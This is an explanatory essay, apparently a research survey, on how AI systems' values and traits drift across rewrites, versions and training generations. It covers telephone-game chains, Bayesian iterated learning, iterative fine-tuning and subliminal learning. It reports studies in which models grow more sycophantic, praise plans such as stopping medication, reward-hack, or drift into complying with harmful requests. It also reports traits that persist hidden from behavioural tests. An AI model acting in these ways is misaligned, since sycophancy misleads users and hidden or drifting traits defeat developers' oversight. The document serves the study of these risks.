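A rule that ties every version to version 0 also preserves version 0's mistakes. Readers of Armstrong's post made this objection to letting the first version veto later ones. One argued that a deeply racist person would reject any future self who was not racist, however much that self had learned. Another compared Armstrong to an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next.

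Nora Ammann makes a more general case for protecting some changes of value. She holds that whether a change is legitimate depends largely on how far the person whose values change has determined it themselves. Someone may take up a demanding pursuit hoping to come to value things they don't yet appreciate. A society that prevented this would wrong them, even if it left all their present values intact. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that we have often been wrong about what is right or valuable and should leave ourselves room to change our minds.

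She writes about how AI systems may affect human values. It is less clear that keeping an assistant's values fixed would wrong the assistant. But Mill's argument applies to the developers, who may have chosen version 0's values badly. A commenter on *Schelling Shifts* adds that a system might have to change one value to make it consistent with the others, in which case the original value was arguably the mistake.

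Ammann also warns, following the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that explicit measures of a value narrow people's attention. Grades direct students towards what grades capture and away from curiosity or wisdom, which makes it harder to notice that grades leave something out. A developer that judged every version by one rate, fixed years earlier, could have the same problem. It might hold the assistant to 96% and miss a way of misleading people that nobody had thought of when the test was written.

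Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes the same choice for AI advisors that help people live by their own values. An advisor that "chases the horizon" adapts to what its user values now, while one that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values they started with. Lang argues that the advisor should reason with the user about the change. It should accept a radical change only with a radical justification, and ask whether the user is really reconsidering or giving in to weakness.

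On this approach, how a change came about matters as well as its size. Gandhi's change fails this test at the first pill, because a drug lowered his reluctance, not an argument about violence. Armstrong's series is harder to fault, since each version had reasons of a kind. Judging each step separately would probably have approved most of the changes, so a large distance from the original values is still a useful warning.

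One of Armstrong's readers suggested a debate in which the last version has to convince the first. Another asked whether hypnosis would count as convincing. The first reader ruled out any method that the other side would regard as manipulation if it knew all the facts, and someone replied that working out which facts are morally relevant is a large part of the original problem. Another proposal would allow only two or three steps of change and let the person at the end of them raise the number, which would give 95%-Gandhi the power to move the fence.

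Unlike Gandhi, a developer can keep the first version and consult it. The developer could show this archived version 0 the reasons for a change and ask whether it accepts them. Similarly, one audit of agents that rewrite their own instructions used earlier prompts to judge later ones. Version 0 might refuse because it knows less, so its refusal shouldn't settle the matter. But drift can't have affected its answer, though it could have affected the latest version's.

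Suppose version 0 gives seriously ill users their full prognosis at once, and later versions learn to wait until the user asks. The test counts the delay as misleading, and the rate falls by 12 points. The limit is 10 points, so the change fails the comparison with version 0, and the developer has to find out what caused it. If the developer trained the assistant to wait because doctors and patients had argued for it, the developer could publish the change and adopt the new version as its reference. If the assistant learned to wait because users gave higher ratings to conversations without bad news, the developer should reverse the change, even if the latest version can give the doctors' reasons for it.

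## Texts passed from one language model to the next

A developer who adopts a change like that one will probably write down the reasons for it. That record can drift too, because language models may later summarize it, translate it and pass the result on. In a *transmission chain*, a model receives a text, rewrites it and passes only the new version to the next model, as in the children's game of telephone. The text can drift even when the same unchanged model does the rewriting at every step, so drift in the text is not evidence that the model's values have drifted.

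Chains of texts are still useful because they show what happens when something is copied many times with small changes. Researchers can compare each copy with the one before it or with the original, as a developer can with versions of an assistant. They can also run hundreds of chains from very different starting texts, which would cost far too much with retrained models. Sometimes the text affects behavior directly, as when an assistant rewrites its own standing instructions.

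### A copier that is at least 98% accurate

Suppose many texts each state either value A, "never mislead the user", or value B, "don't mislead the user unless the truth would upset them". When a model rewrites a text, it has a 2% chance of changing the value to B if the text states A, and a 0.5% chance of changing it to A if the text states B. Each rewrite therefore has at least a 98% chance of preserving the stated value.

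If aₙ is the share of texts that state A after n steps, then

aₙ₊₁ = 0.98 × aₙ + 0.005 × (1 − aₙ).

The share stops changing when as many texts switch to A as switch away from it. That happens when 0.02 × a = 0.005 × (1 − a), so a = 0.005/(0.005 + 0.02) = 0.2. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from 0.2 by 1 − 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.975, which gives

aₙ = 0.2 + (a₀ − 0.2) × 0.975ⁿ.

| Steps | Share stating A if all began with A | Share stating A if all began with B | Texts changed by the latest step, if all began with A |
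|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 82% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 43% | 14% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 26% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

A stepwise test detects very little of this change. At each step, it shows a change in no more than 2% of the texts that began with A, and this share falls as the chain goes on, so the copying seems to be getting more faithful. The chain would fail a baseline test with a limit of 10 percentage points at the sixth step, when 89% of these texts still state A.

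The long-run share of texts that state A depends only on the ratio between the two error rates, so reducing both rates by the same proportion slows the drift but doesn't change that share. If the copier made a tenth as many errors of each kind, 91% of the texts that began with A would still state it after 50 steps, but the long-run share would again be 20%. If the rates were swapped, so that A became B in 0.5% of rewrites and B became A in 2%, the copier would be just as accurate by the 98% standard, but the long-run share of A would be 80%.

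After 100 steps, the copier affects the share much more than the original does. Starting with B instead of A changes the share by 8 points, while starting with A but using the copier with the swapped rates changes it by 55 points.

### Attractors in rewritten text

Real texts have many properties, and nobody knows a model's error rates in advance, so in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured where chains end up. They used 20 texts written by people and six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model ran five 50-step chains from each text under one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

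They scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity is a score from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly how many years of schooling a reader needs, estimated from sentence length and the share of hard words. Length is the number of characters.

To find out whether different starting texts were converging, they fitted a straight line to the results for each model, instruction and property:

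final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, applying this relation repeatedly leads to the value I/(1 − s), whatever the starting point. They call this value the attractor's position, and 1 − s its strength. A strength of 1 means that the initial text makes no difference to the final value, and a strength of 0 means that there is no pull. Applied to the two-state example after 50 steps, the method gives a line with I = 0.144 and s = 0.282. The attractor's position is then 0.144/0.718 = 0.2, and its strength is 0.72. The method can therefore find a chain's final value long before the chain reaches it.

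Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination of model, instruction and property. That is a weak result by itself, since even a slope of 0.95 would count as an attractor, but the differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for any other property, including length, and toxicity quickly fell to near zero in most chains. Attractors were also strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The positions of the attractors differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

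A single attractor is sometimes too simple to describe the results. With both Llama models, the positivity scores clustered around two separate values. A straight-line fit can give only one attractor position, which may lie between those values, where few texts end up.

The pull on toxicity seems to come partly from how developers train these models. The researchers compared two of the models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and the training appeared to strengthen the pull on toxicity and weaken the pull on difficulty. The loss of toxicity makes the copy less faithful, even though most people would welcome it.

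Small biases that hardly show after one step can become large after many. A single rewrite left the difficulty of texts about the same, but repeated rewriting changed it dramatically. The ranking of models can also change. When told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic output than the smaller Llama 3 model after one step, but much more toxic output by the ninth. A one-step comparison would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model for a long chain.

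### Why the copier's expectations win

Long before language models existed, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce stories and images from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The chains drifted towards what the participants were already inclined to think. In later experiments, people learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person had seen, the chains tended towards preferred forms such as a straight rising line. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares Bartlett's results with similar convergence in AI systems that alternate between text and pictures.

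*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the mathematical explanation. Each learner in its model sees some data, such as a set of sentences, and infers which hypothesis, such as a particular language, produced it. The learner then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. All the learners start with the same *prior*, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. They combine it with the data by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

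A prior can outweigh fairly clear data. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of someone who hears a sentence about buying a bear, or perhaps a pear, at the farmers' market. The sound fits "bear" perfectly, scoring 1, and "pear" slightly less well, scoring 0.8. But the listener's prior is 0.1 for "bear" and 0.9 for "pear". Multiplying each score by its prior gives 0.1 and 0.72, so the probability that the word was "pear" is 0.72/0.82, or 88%.

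Griffiths and Kalish prove that if each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to these final probabilities, the chain converges to the prior. The central step is short. Suppose that the probability of each hypothesis h already matches its prior probability, P(h). The next learner then sees data d with its overall probability, P(d), and adopts h with probability

Σ P(h|d) × P(d) = Σ P(d|h) × P(h) = P(h),

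where the sums run over all possible data. The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. So once a chain has reached the prior it stays there, and a standard result about random processes shows that it gets there from any start, under conditions discussed below. The intuition is that the first learner's data enter the chain only once, whereas the prior affects every step.

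The two-state example fits this theorem exactly. Suppose that the copiers' prior is 20% for A and 80% for B, and that about 0.4% of texts come out reading as the opposite of what the writer meant. A copier who reads a text stating A has to consider that it might be a slip. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer meant B is

(0.8 × 0.004)/(0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.996) ≈ 1.6%.

Adding the 0.4% of texts that really are slips gives a 2% chance of going from A to B. In the other direction, a copier doubts a text stating B only about 0.1% of the time, so adding the slips gives a 0.5% chance of going from B to A. Because the text is so clear, the prior makes a difference of only one or two percent in a single step, but it determines the result over a long enough chain.

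However, the theorem holds only under certain conditions. If the copiers in this example always chose the more probable value instead of picking at random, they would accept the value in every text they read. The only errors would then be the 0.4% of slips in each direction, and the long-run share of A would be 50%, not 20%. Griffiths and Kalish show more generally that when learners choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on how much information passes between them as well as on their prior. The chain must also be able to leave every state. If texts stating A or B never changed, every later text would state the same value as the original.

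Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and the general tendencies of a learning method, so a prior need not be a belief. In a language model, it would include the tendency, acquired in training, to write some things rather than others.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) runs chains of this kind to estimate models' priors, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that models have priors and define an attractor only as the value the measurements move toward. The theorem therefore explains how a weak tendency can come to dominate better than it predicts what a particular model will do. Both the theorem and the two-state example hold even when every step is done carefully.

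### What keeps a copy close to the original

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from news articles, film scripts and book summaries. The researchers compared each new English version with the original, which made this a baseline test. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke each version into separate statements and checked them against the original.

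In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After the story had been translated into Thai and back ten times, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. After 50 times, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100, a small car received it following a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout, but the driver disappeared and the fine became compensation.

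The choice of language made a large difference. On the news articles, the Llama model lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral more than five times as fast. Losses were worst when two models took turns and each round trip passed through four languages. The original supported only about 5% of the statements in the text after ten rounds, and about 4% after 100. The tenth version would therefore have made a poor reference version.

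Telling the model not to add, omit or modify any details limited the distortion. So did lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature close to zero, texts translated through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilized, while at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. Mohamed and colleagues tested both measures on only 30 news articles with one fairly small model, so it is unclear how well either would work with other texts or models.

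A follow-up study helps explain the effect of temperature. When a model always picks the most probable next word, its output depends almost entirely on its input. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that chains of rephrased sentences then soon settle on one sentence or repeat a short cycle. One model alternated endlessly between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Different models settled on different wordings. Once a chain reaches a sentence that the model returns unchanged, it passes every later stepwise test, whether or not that sentence is close to the original.

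When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase sentences 500 times with more randomness, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the chains still produced at least one sentence in the last 50 steps that had not appeared before. This is evidence against the simplest picture of attractors, in which every text ends up at one fixed point. But any difference in wording counts as new here, even "start" for "begin", so a chain could keep producing new sentences indefinitely while its toxicity, or the value it states, stayed the same.

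Such experiments have also been criticized because their results depend on the instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behavior with language models, repeated an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages lost their similarity to the original significantly faster. These chains did not differ significantly from chains told to be as inaccurate as possible, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.079) and the test may have missed a real difference. The audit concludes that the accuracy in the earlier study came from the instruction and not from a natural tendency of the agents.

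The audit also objects to having models rephrase messages with no memory of anything else, and cites Perez and colleagues as an example. But people interpret a rumor in light of what they already believe and remember before they repeat it. The objection counts against treating the chains as models of human society, which is the audit's main concern. It is much weaker when the chains are used to study AI systems, since software often does give a model only a text and an instruction.

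The "copier" is the model together with a particular instruction, temperature and task. In the two-state example, a new instruction could slow the drift by lowering both error rates, or change where the text ends up by changing the ratio between them. An attractor measured under one instruction may therefore not exist under another.

### Results with newer models

The problem persists with more capable models. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each experiment 100 times. For one experiment, they wrote ten texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, they had all moved close to 4.4, and their range had shrunk by 87.5%.

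Texts that started out assertive ended at 4.54 on average, slightly above the 4.29 average for texts that started out cautious. With 1,000 chains, the researchers could detect this difference statistically, but nobody could reliably infer from one final text how confident its original had been.

Another experiment tracked 26 details in a news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. The article shrank from 195 words to about 50, and about nine of the details were left at the end. Most of the details that disappeared did so in the first 20 steps, but the name of the city always survived. Expressions of doubt, such as the description of the budget as "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step.

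The experiment closest to the subject of values used a text about how organizations should handle personal data. The text set out three views, based on the benefits of access, the risks of misuse and the need for trust, and said that every approach had drawbacks. After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. They did not become strongly partisan, as advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their language became more like a set of instructions. If a developer's statement of values said that honesty and kindness can conflict and that neither always comes first, a chain like this might still mention both values but omit that they can conflict.

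Some of these losses followed directly from the task, because Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to share "the important parts" of what it had received. Still, models often receive such instructions in practice, and readers may not notice what is missing. Participants who read texts from the ends of chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

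Repeated editing can do similar damage to a document even if nobody asks for a summary. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields, including programming and music notation. After 20 interactions, three of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. At a constant rate, each interaction would corrupt about 1.4% of the still-intact content, which is close to the error rate in the two-state example.

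The models made sparse but severe errors, which then compounded. A stepwise test has a fair chance of catching such an error, because the document suddenly differs a great deal from the previous version. The test is much worse at catching a steady tendency to drop qualifications, since each omission looks like ordinary tidying.

Giving each model the original text instead of the latest version is often a simpler remedy than testing every copy. In the two-state example, every copy made directly from a text stating A has a 98% chance of stating A, so the hundredth such copy is as reliable as the first.

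## Models trained on their predecessors' outputs

Developers can copy a model by having it write a set of examples and then training the next model on them. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, repeated this over many cycles to test whether a tendency such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) grows from one model to the next. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. The researchers found that tendencies usually persist or fade. The main exception was a kind of training in which each new model started from the last one instead of from the original.

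### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe and colleagues took models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and trained them on small sets of examples that displayed a particular trait. The seven traits were a mystical tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, for which the examples gave reckless financial advice. Each resulting *seed model* produced training data for a successor, which did the same for the next model. There were three kinds of training:

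- In chat training, a model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and its successor learned to imitate the answers.
- In document training, a model turned a neutral opening line into a whole document, and its successor learned from the documents. This stands in, on a tiny scale, for models that learn from web pages that earlier models wrote. Only three of the traits made sense in this setting.
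- In preference training, the successor learned from pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version best. Roe and colleagues tested four traits in this way.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the answers to 12 questions per trait. It scored them from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and, separately, for coherence. If s₀ is the seed model's trait score and sⱼ is the score after cycle j, a run counts as amplification when

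sⱼ − s₀ ≥ 15 for at least one j ≥ 4.

This is a baseline test with the seed model as the reference version, although it limits only rises. A stepwise test with the same limit could miss slow growth. The definition misses growth in any trait on which the seed model already scores above 85, because the score has no room to rise 15 points. It also relies on a single judge. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in that judge's scores, and they warn against comparing scores across traits.

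### What repeated imitation does

In the main chat and document experiments, each cycle restarted from the original model, so a trait could reach the next model only through the examples. Most traits faded or stayed about the same, and a trait grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 document-training runs. With enough examples, the bliss trait persisted through 20 cycles of chat training.

When a trait did grow, small changes to the setup could stop it. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues also repeated some of the chat-training setups in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the seed model and changed only the random choices made afterwards, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained the seed model too.

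Growth depends less on chance than that last figure suggests. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples barely produced the trait, while 16 produced it quite strongly, so many of the retrained seed models probably had no hopelessness to pass on. With the original seed models, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats.

Growth also tended to ruin the models' writing. In one lucky run, the final model replied almost entirely in lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural protection, because an incoherent model poses little threat. The protection looks weaker for sycophancy, because the models that became more sycophantic repeated themselves but still sounded fluent, and they praised users for plans such as stopping their medication.

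The fading seems like good news because all seven traits are odd or unwelcome, but if the seed examples had taught scrupulous honesty, the same curves would show a lineage losing it. The lucky trait's fall to almost nothing would fail any baseline test that limited change from the seed model in both directions. A test that used the original model as its baseline would show the same lineage returning to where it started, because the original model never had the trait.

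### Continuing from the last model or starting again

Preference training, by contrast, strengthened some traits when each model started from its predecessor's weights. Luck and bliss rose cycle after cycle, becoming extreme in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When Roe and colleagues instead restarted every cycle from the original model, the traits mostly didn't grow. The one exception used a large set of examples and a constant learning rate, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

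An example shows why restarting helps. Suppose the original model scores 10 for a trait, and one cycle of training can raise the starting model's score by at most 8 points.

| Cycle | Highest possible score if each model continues from the last | Highest possible score if each model restarts from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 18 |
| 5 | 50 | 18 |
| 10 | 90 | 18 |

If each step can change a trait by at most d, n cycles of continued training can change it by up to n × d. With restarts from the original model, every model is one update away from the original, so the limit stays at d however long the lineage becomes. This limit holds even if nobody measures the trait, so it also covers tendencies no one has thought to test, which a baseline test can't.

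However, d can be large. In the chat experiments, a single round of training on about 18 examples raised hopelessness from almost nothing to a score above 80. Restarting stops changes from piling up in the weights, but it doesn't make any one change small. It also discards everything useful the model has learned since the starting point, and a developer who repeats that training may bring back the unwanted trait too.

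Training without restarts is not enough by itself to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues also ran document training without restarts and found no significant growth. In chat training, hopelessness sometimes grew and sometimes collapsed, whether or not the models restarted. Their preference training differs from imitation because it teaches each model to be more like its predecessor and less like the original, which continually pushes the models in the same direction.

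Their comparison also changes both the starting weights and the reference model. Preference training penalizes distance from a reference model, which in these experiments was whichever model the cycle started from, so in the continuing runs the reference changed with each cycle. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort one model, using it as the next reference carries the distortion forward. A fixed reference might have provided some of the benefit even without restarting the weights.

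### Earlier evidence of growth and collapse

Some earlier work had suggested that growth was the normal result. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, a study of the now very old model GPT-2, political bias, particularly towards the right, grew with every cycle of training on the model's own output. None of the three remedies the researchers tried stopped this growth, even when they limited the loss of writing quality. In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified separate sets of neurons behind the bias and the loss of quality, which suggests that one can occur without the other.

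That loss of quality is called *model collapse*. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) explain that when a model is trained on its own outputs, they become less varied, as common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear. This can begin within a few rounds of training.

Even if every model copies its predecessor without bias, rare patterns can disappear and the lineage can end far from its starting point. Suppose 2 of 100 training texts mention that honesty can conflict with kindness. The next model learns this share exactly and writes 100 new texts, each with a 2% chance of mentioning the conflict. The chance that none of them do is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and once the idea is gone, no later model can recover it from the texts. The expected share stays at 2% at every step, but the share in any one lineage drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%. Xie and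 Hu report a general result of this kind for language models trained only on synthetic text. They find that only one outcome remains in the long run, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

The usual remedy is to keep adding human-written data instead of replacing it. Like restarting, this gives every generation some input from a source that doesn't drift.

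### Experiments that complicate the picture

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias grew despite restarting. They studied a bias the model already had, not one they had implanted. A small Qwen model with half a billion parameters read short biographies and chose between two professions for each person. The researchers measured how much its accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession. They then trained models on biographies that earlier models had written, either by completing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography or by following three examples.

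| Training | Before | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real openings, continuing | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Real openings, restarting | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Three examples, continuing | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Three examples, restarting | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

With real openings, most of the rise under restarting came in the first cycle, as a fixed limit on one update would lead us to expect, and the peak was lower than under continuing. With three examples, the restarted models' bias kept rising until the fourth cycle and ended well above that of the continuing models. But the continuing models had also lost much of their general ability. Their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 25%, the level expected from guessing,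 so their lower bias is hardly a success. Scores also swing by 4 points or more between neighboring cycles, so small differences are hard to interpret. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly reduces the problem. The safer reading is that restarting limits how strong a bias can become in the weights, while the training data can still carry the bias forward and strengthen it within that limit.

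*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a more worrying result, obtained without implanting any trait. The models initially refused the harmful requests used in training. At each step, a model learned to answer as it would have with a harmless extra cue before the prompt, and the updated model then became the teacher for the next step. On a standard set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to as much as 97% for one model and from 26% to 94% for another, while performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact. If training went on long enough, the outputs eventually turned into nonsense, but the models became unsafe well before that.

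These figures come from the point in training when the models scored worst for safety, and randomly chosen harmless training questions did not have this effect. Still, the experiment shows that data other than preference pairs can also push a model steadily in one direction. The researchers suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the shift. They did not test restarting, though the arithmetic suggests it would help here too.

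The effect was also stronger in larger models, across a range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Roe and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on chat examples, but their preference experiments used only a 4-billion-parameter model. So their findings may not carry over to the much larger models and datasets that leading developers use.

A lineage can improve on one fault while getting worse on another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave 108 models various faults and then trained each model for one round to agree more with itself across different samples or wordings. This usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training removes faults that come and go and strengthens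 those that are stable. Because each model was trained for only one round, it is unclear whether the changes would continue.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from released products, in which the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins in their metaphors. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time, and it rose further with later models. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favor answers that mentioned such creatures. Some of those answers then became training examples, and the habit spread to conversations that did not use the personality. It increased again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality and had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Much as in the laboratory, a reward started the habit and reused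 outputs helped to spread it. Goblins are harmless, but if a reward had slightly favored flattery, the flattery could have spread in the same way and been harder to spot.

### Traits in data that never mention them

OpenAI responded partly by filtering out training examples that mentioned the creatures, but filtering may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a model that liked owls write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. Broad misalignment passed between models in the same way. The researchers call this effect *subliminal learning*.

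In earlier experiments, subliminal learning worked only if the two models shared the same base or behaved very similarly. Restarting every generation from one original model meets that condition. Even different models may be susceptible, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two models need not share their initial weights, training text, size or architecture.

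Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed an owl preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. When asked to choose an animal, the seed models mentioned owls every time, the first generation did in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model never did in 300 attempts. After the initial drop, the rate fell by an average of less than 4 percentage points per generation. Changes that small could easily pass a stepwise test, but they added up to more than 34 points. The figures come from only three lineages, two of which the researchers selected because the filter had left them plenty of training data, so they are not typical rates of decay.

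The tenth-generation models also retained more of the trait than their answers showed. They had been trained with Qwen's default standing instructions, and when Vo and colleagues removed those instructions, none of the 180 answers mentioned an owl. But the models' internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. When the researchers added this shift to the original base model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers without the default instructions. A behavioral test run only without those instructions would have found no difference between the base model and its descendants.

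The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model may pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. For example, if the teacher's favorite color is emerald, the student may shift more towards another color. A developer who tracked only the original trait could conclude that it was fading and miss that a similar one was growing.

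## Seven rounds of continual training: when steps add up and when they cancel

The assistant's rate fell from 96% to 56% over 20 updates because every update lowered it by 2 points. If ten of them had raised it by 2 points instead, version 20 would have been back at 96%. A stepwise test that measures only the size of each change gives the same result for both lineages. To predict where a lineage will end up, a developer also needs to know how the directions of its updates are related.

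### Three ways for a hundred steps to combine

A value profile with many parts is like a position on a map with many dimensions, and each update is a move across that map. Write v₁, v₂, …, vₙ for the moves. The total change is their sum, and multiplying out its square gives

|v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ|² = |v₁|² + |v₂|² + … + |vₙ|² + 2 × (sum of vₐ · v_b over all pairs of updates).

The squared total change equals the sum of the squared steps plus an interaction term for each pair of steps. This term is positive if the two steps move the profile in broadly the same direction, negative if they move it in broadly opposite directions, and zero if they are at right angles, for example if one changes only honesty and the other only politeness.

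If a model takes 100 steps, each of length 0.01, the squared lengths add up to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, whatever the steps' directions. There are 4,950 pairs of steps, so if all the steps point the same way, the interactions between pairs add another 2 × 4,950 × 0.0001 = 0.99.

| How the steps are related | Sum of squared steps | Interactions | Squared total | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
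| All in the same direction | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 |
| All at right angles | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Each reverses the one before | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

After n steps of size d, a model is furthest from its starting point, at a distance of n × d, if every step goes in the same direction. If the steps are unrelated, the distance is only about √n × d, so it takes four times as many steps to go twice as far. If the steps oppose one another, the model can stay near its starting point indefinitely.

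A single rate can only rise or fall, so its steps are never at right angles. But if updates raise or lower it at random, the interactions cancel on average and the same √n rule applies. With 2-point steps, the assistant would typically be about 9 points from its original rate after 20 updates, and 40 points away after 400 if nothing pulled it back. At one new version every five hours, 400 updates take less than three months. A lineage would therefore eventually exceed a 10-point limit even without a steady push.

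### Seven languages, three ways to learn them

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Hao Wu measured how the steps combined in a real model. The experiment measured the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from an input. It did not measure values, so it can show how updates to a large language model combine but not whether such a model keeps its values.

The model, from the Qwen family, has 125 billion parameters and a separate memory table that it consults for short sequences of words. Wu taught it to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, beginning with Northern Sami and Navajo and ending with Amharic. There were three methods, each with the same 5,000 examples per language:

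- changing only entries in the memory table
- training one adapter, a small set of added weights, throughout all seven rounds
- training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the model before the next

After each round, Wu gave the model the same mathematics and programming problems, which had nothing to do with the training, and compared its representations with those of the original model. A change of 100% means the difference was as large as the original representation. The ratio in the table is the squared final change divided by the sum of the squared changes in the seven rounds. It would be 1 if the changes were unrelated to each other, and 7 if they were all the same size and in the same direction.

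| Method | Problems | Final change from the original | Change if the rounds had been unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | Mathematics | 26% | 69% | 0.145 |
| Memory table | Code | 15% | 35% | 0.190 |
| Merged adapters | Mathematics | 64% | 101% | 0.405 |
| Merged adapters | Code | 35% | 55% | 0.405 |
| Shared adapter | Mathematics | 97% | 130% | 0.559 |
| Shared adapter | Code | 39% | 62% | 0.392 |

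All six ratios are below 1, so later rounds partly undid earlier ones with every method. This was clearest with the memory table, where each of the seven rounds moved the representations on the mathematics problems by about 26%, but the model finished 26% from where it began. It was 25% away after the first language and stayed between 21% and 26% from then on.

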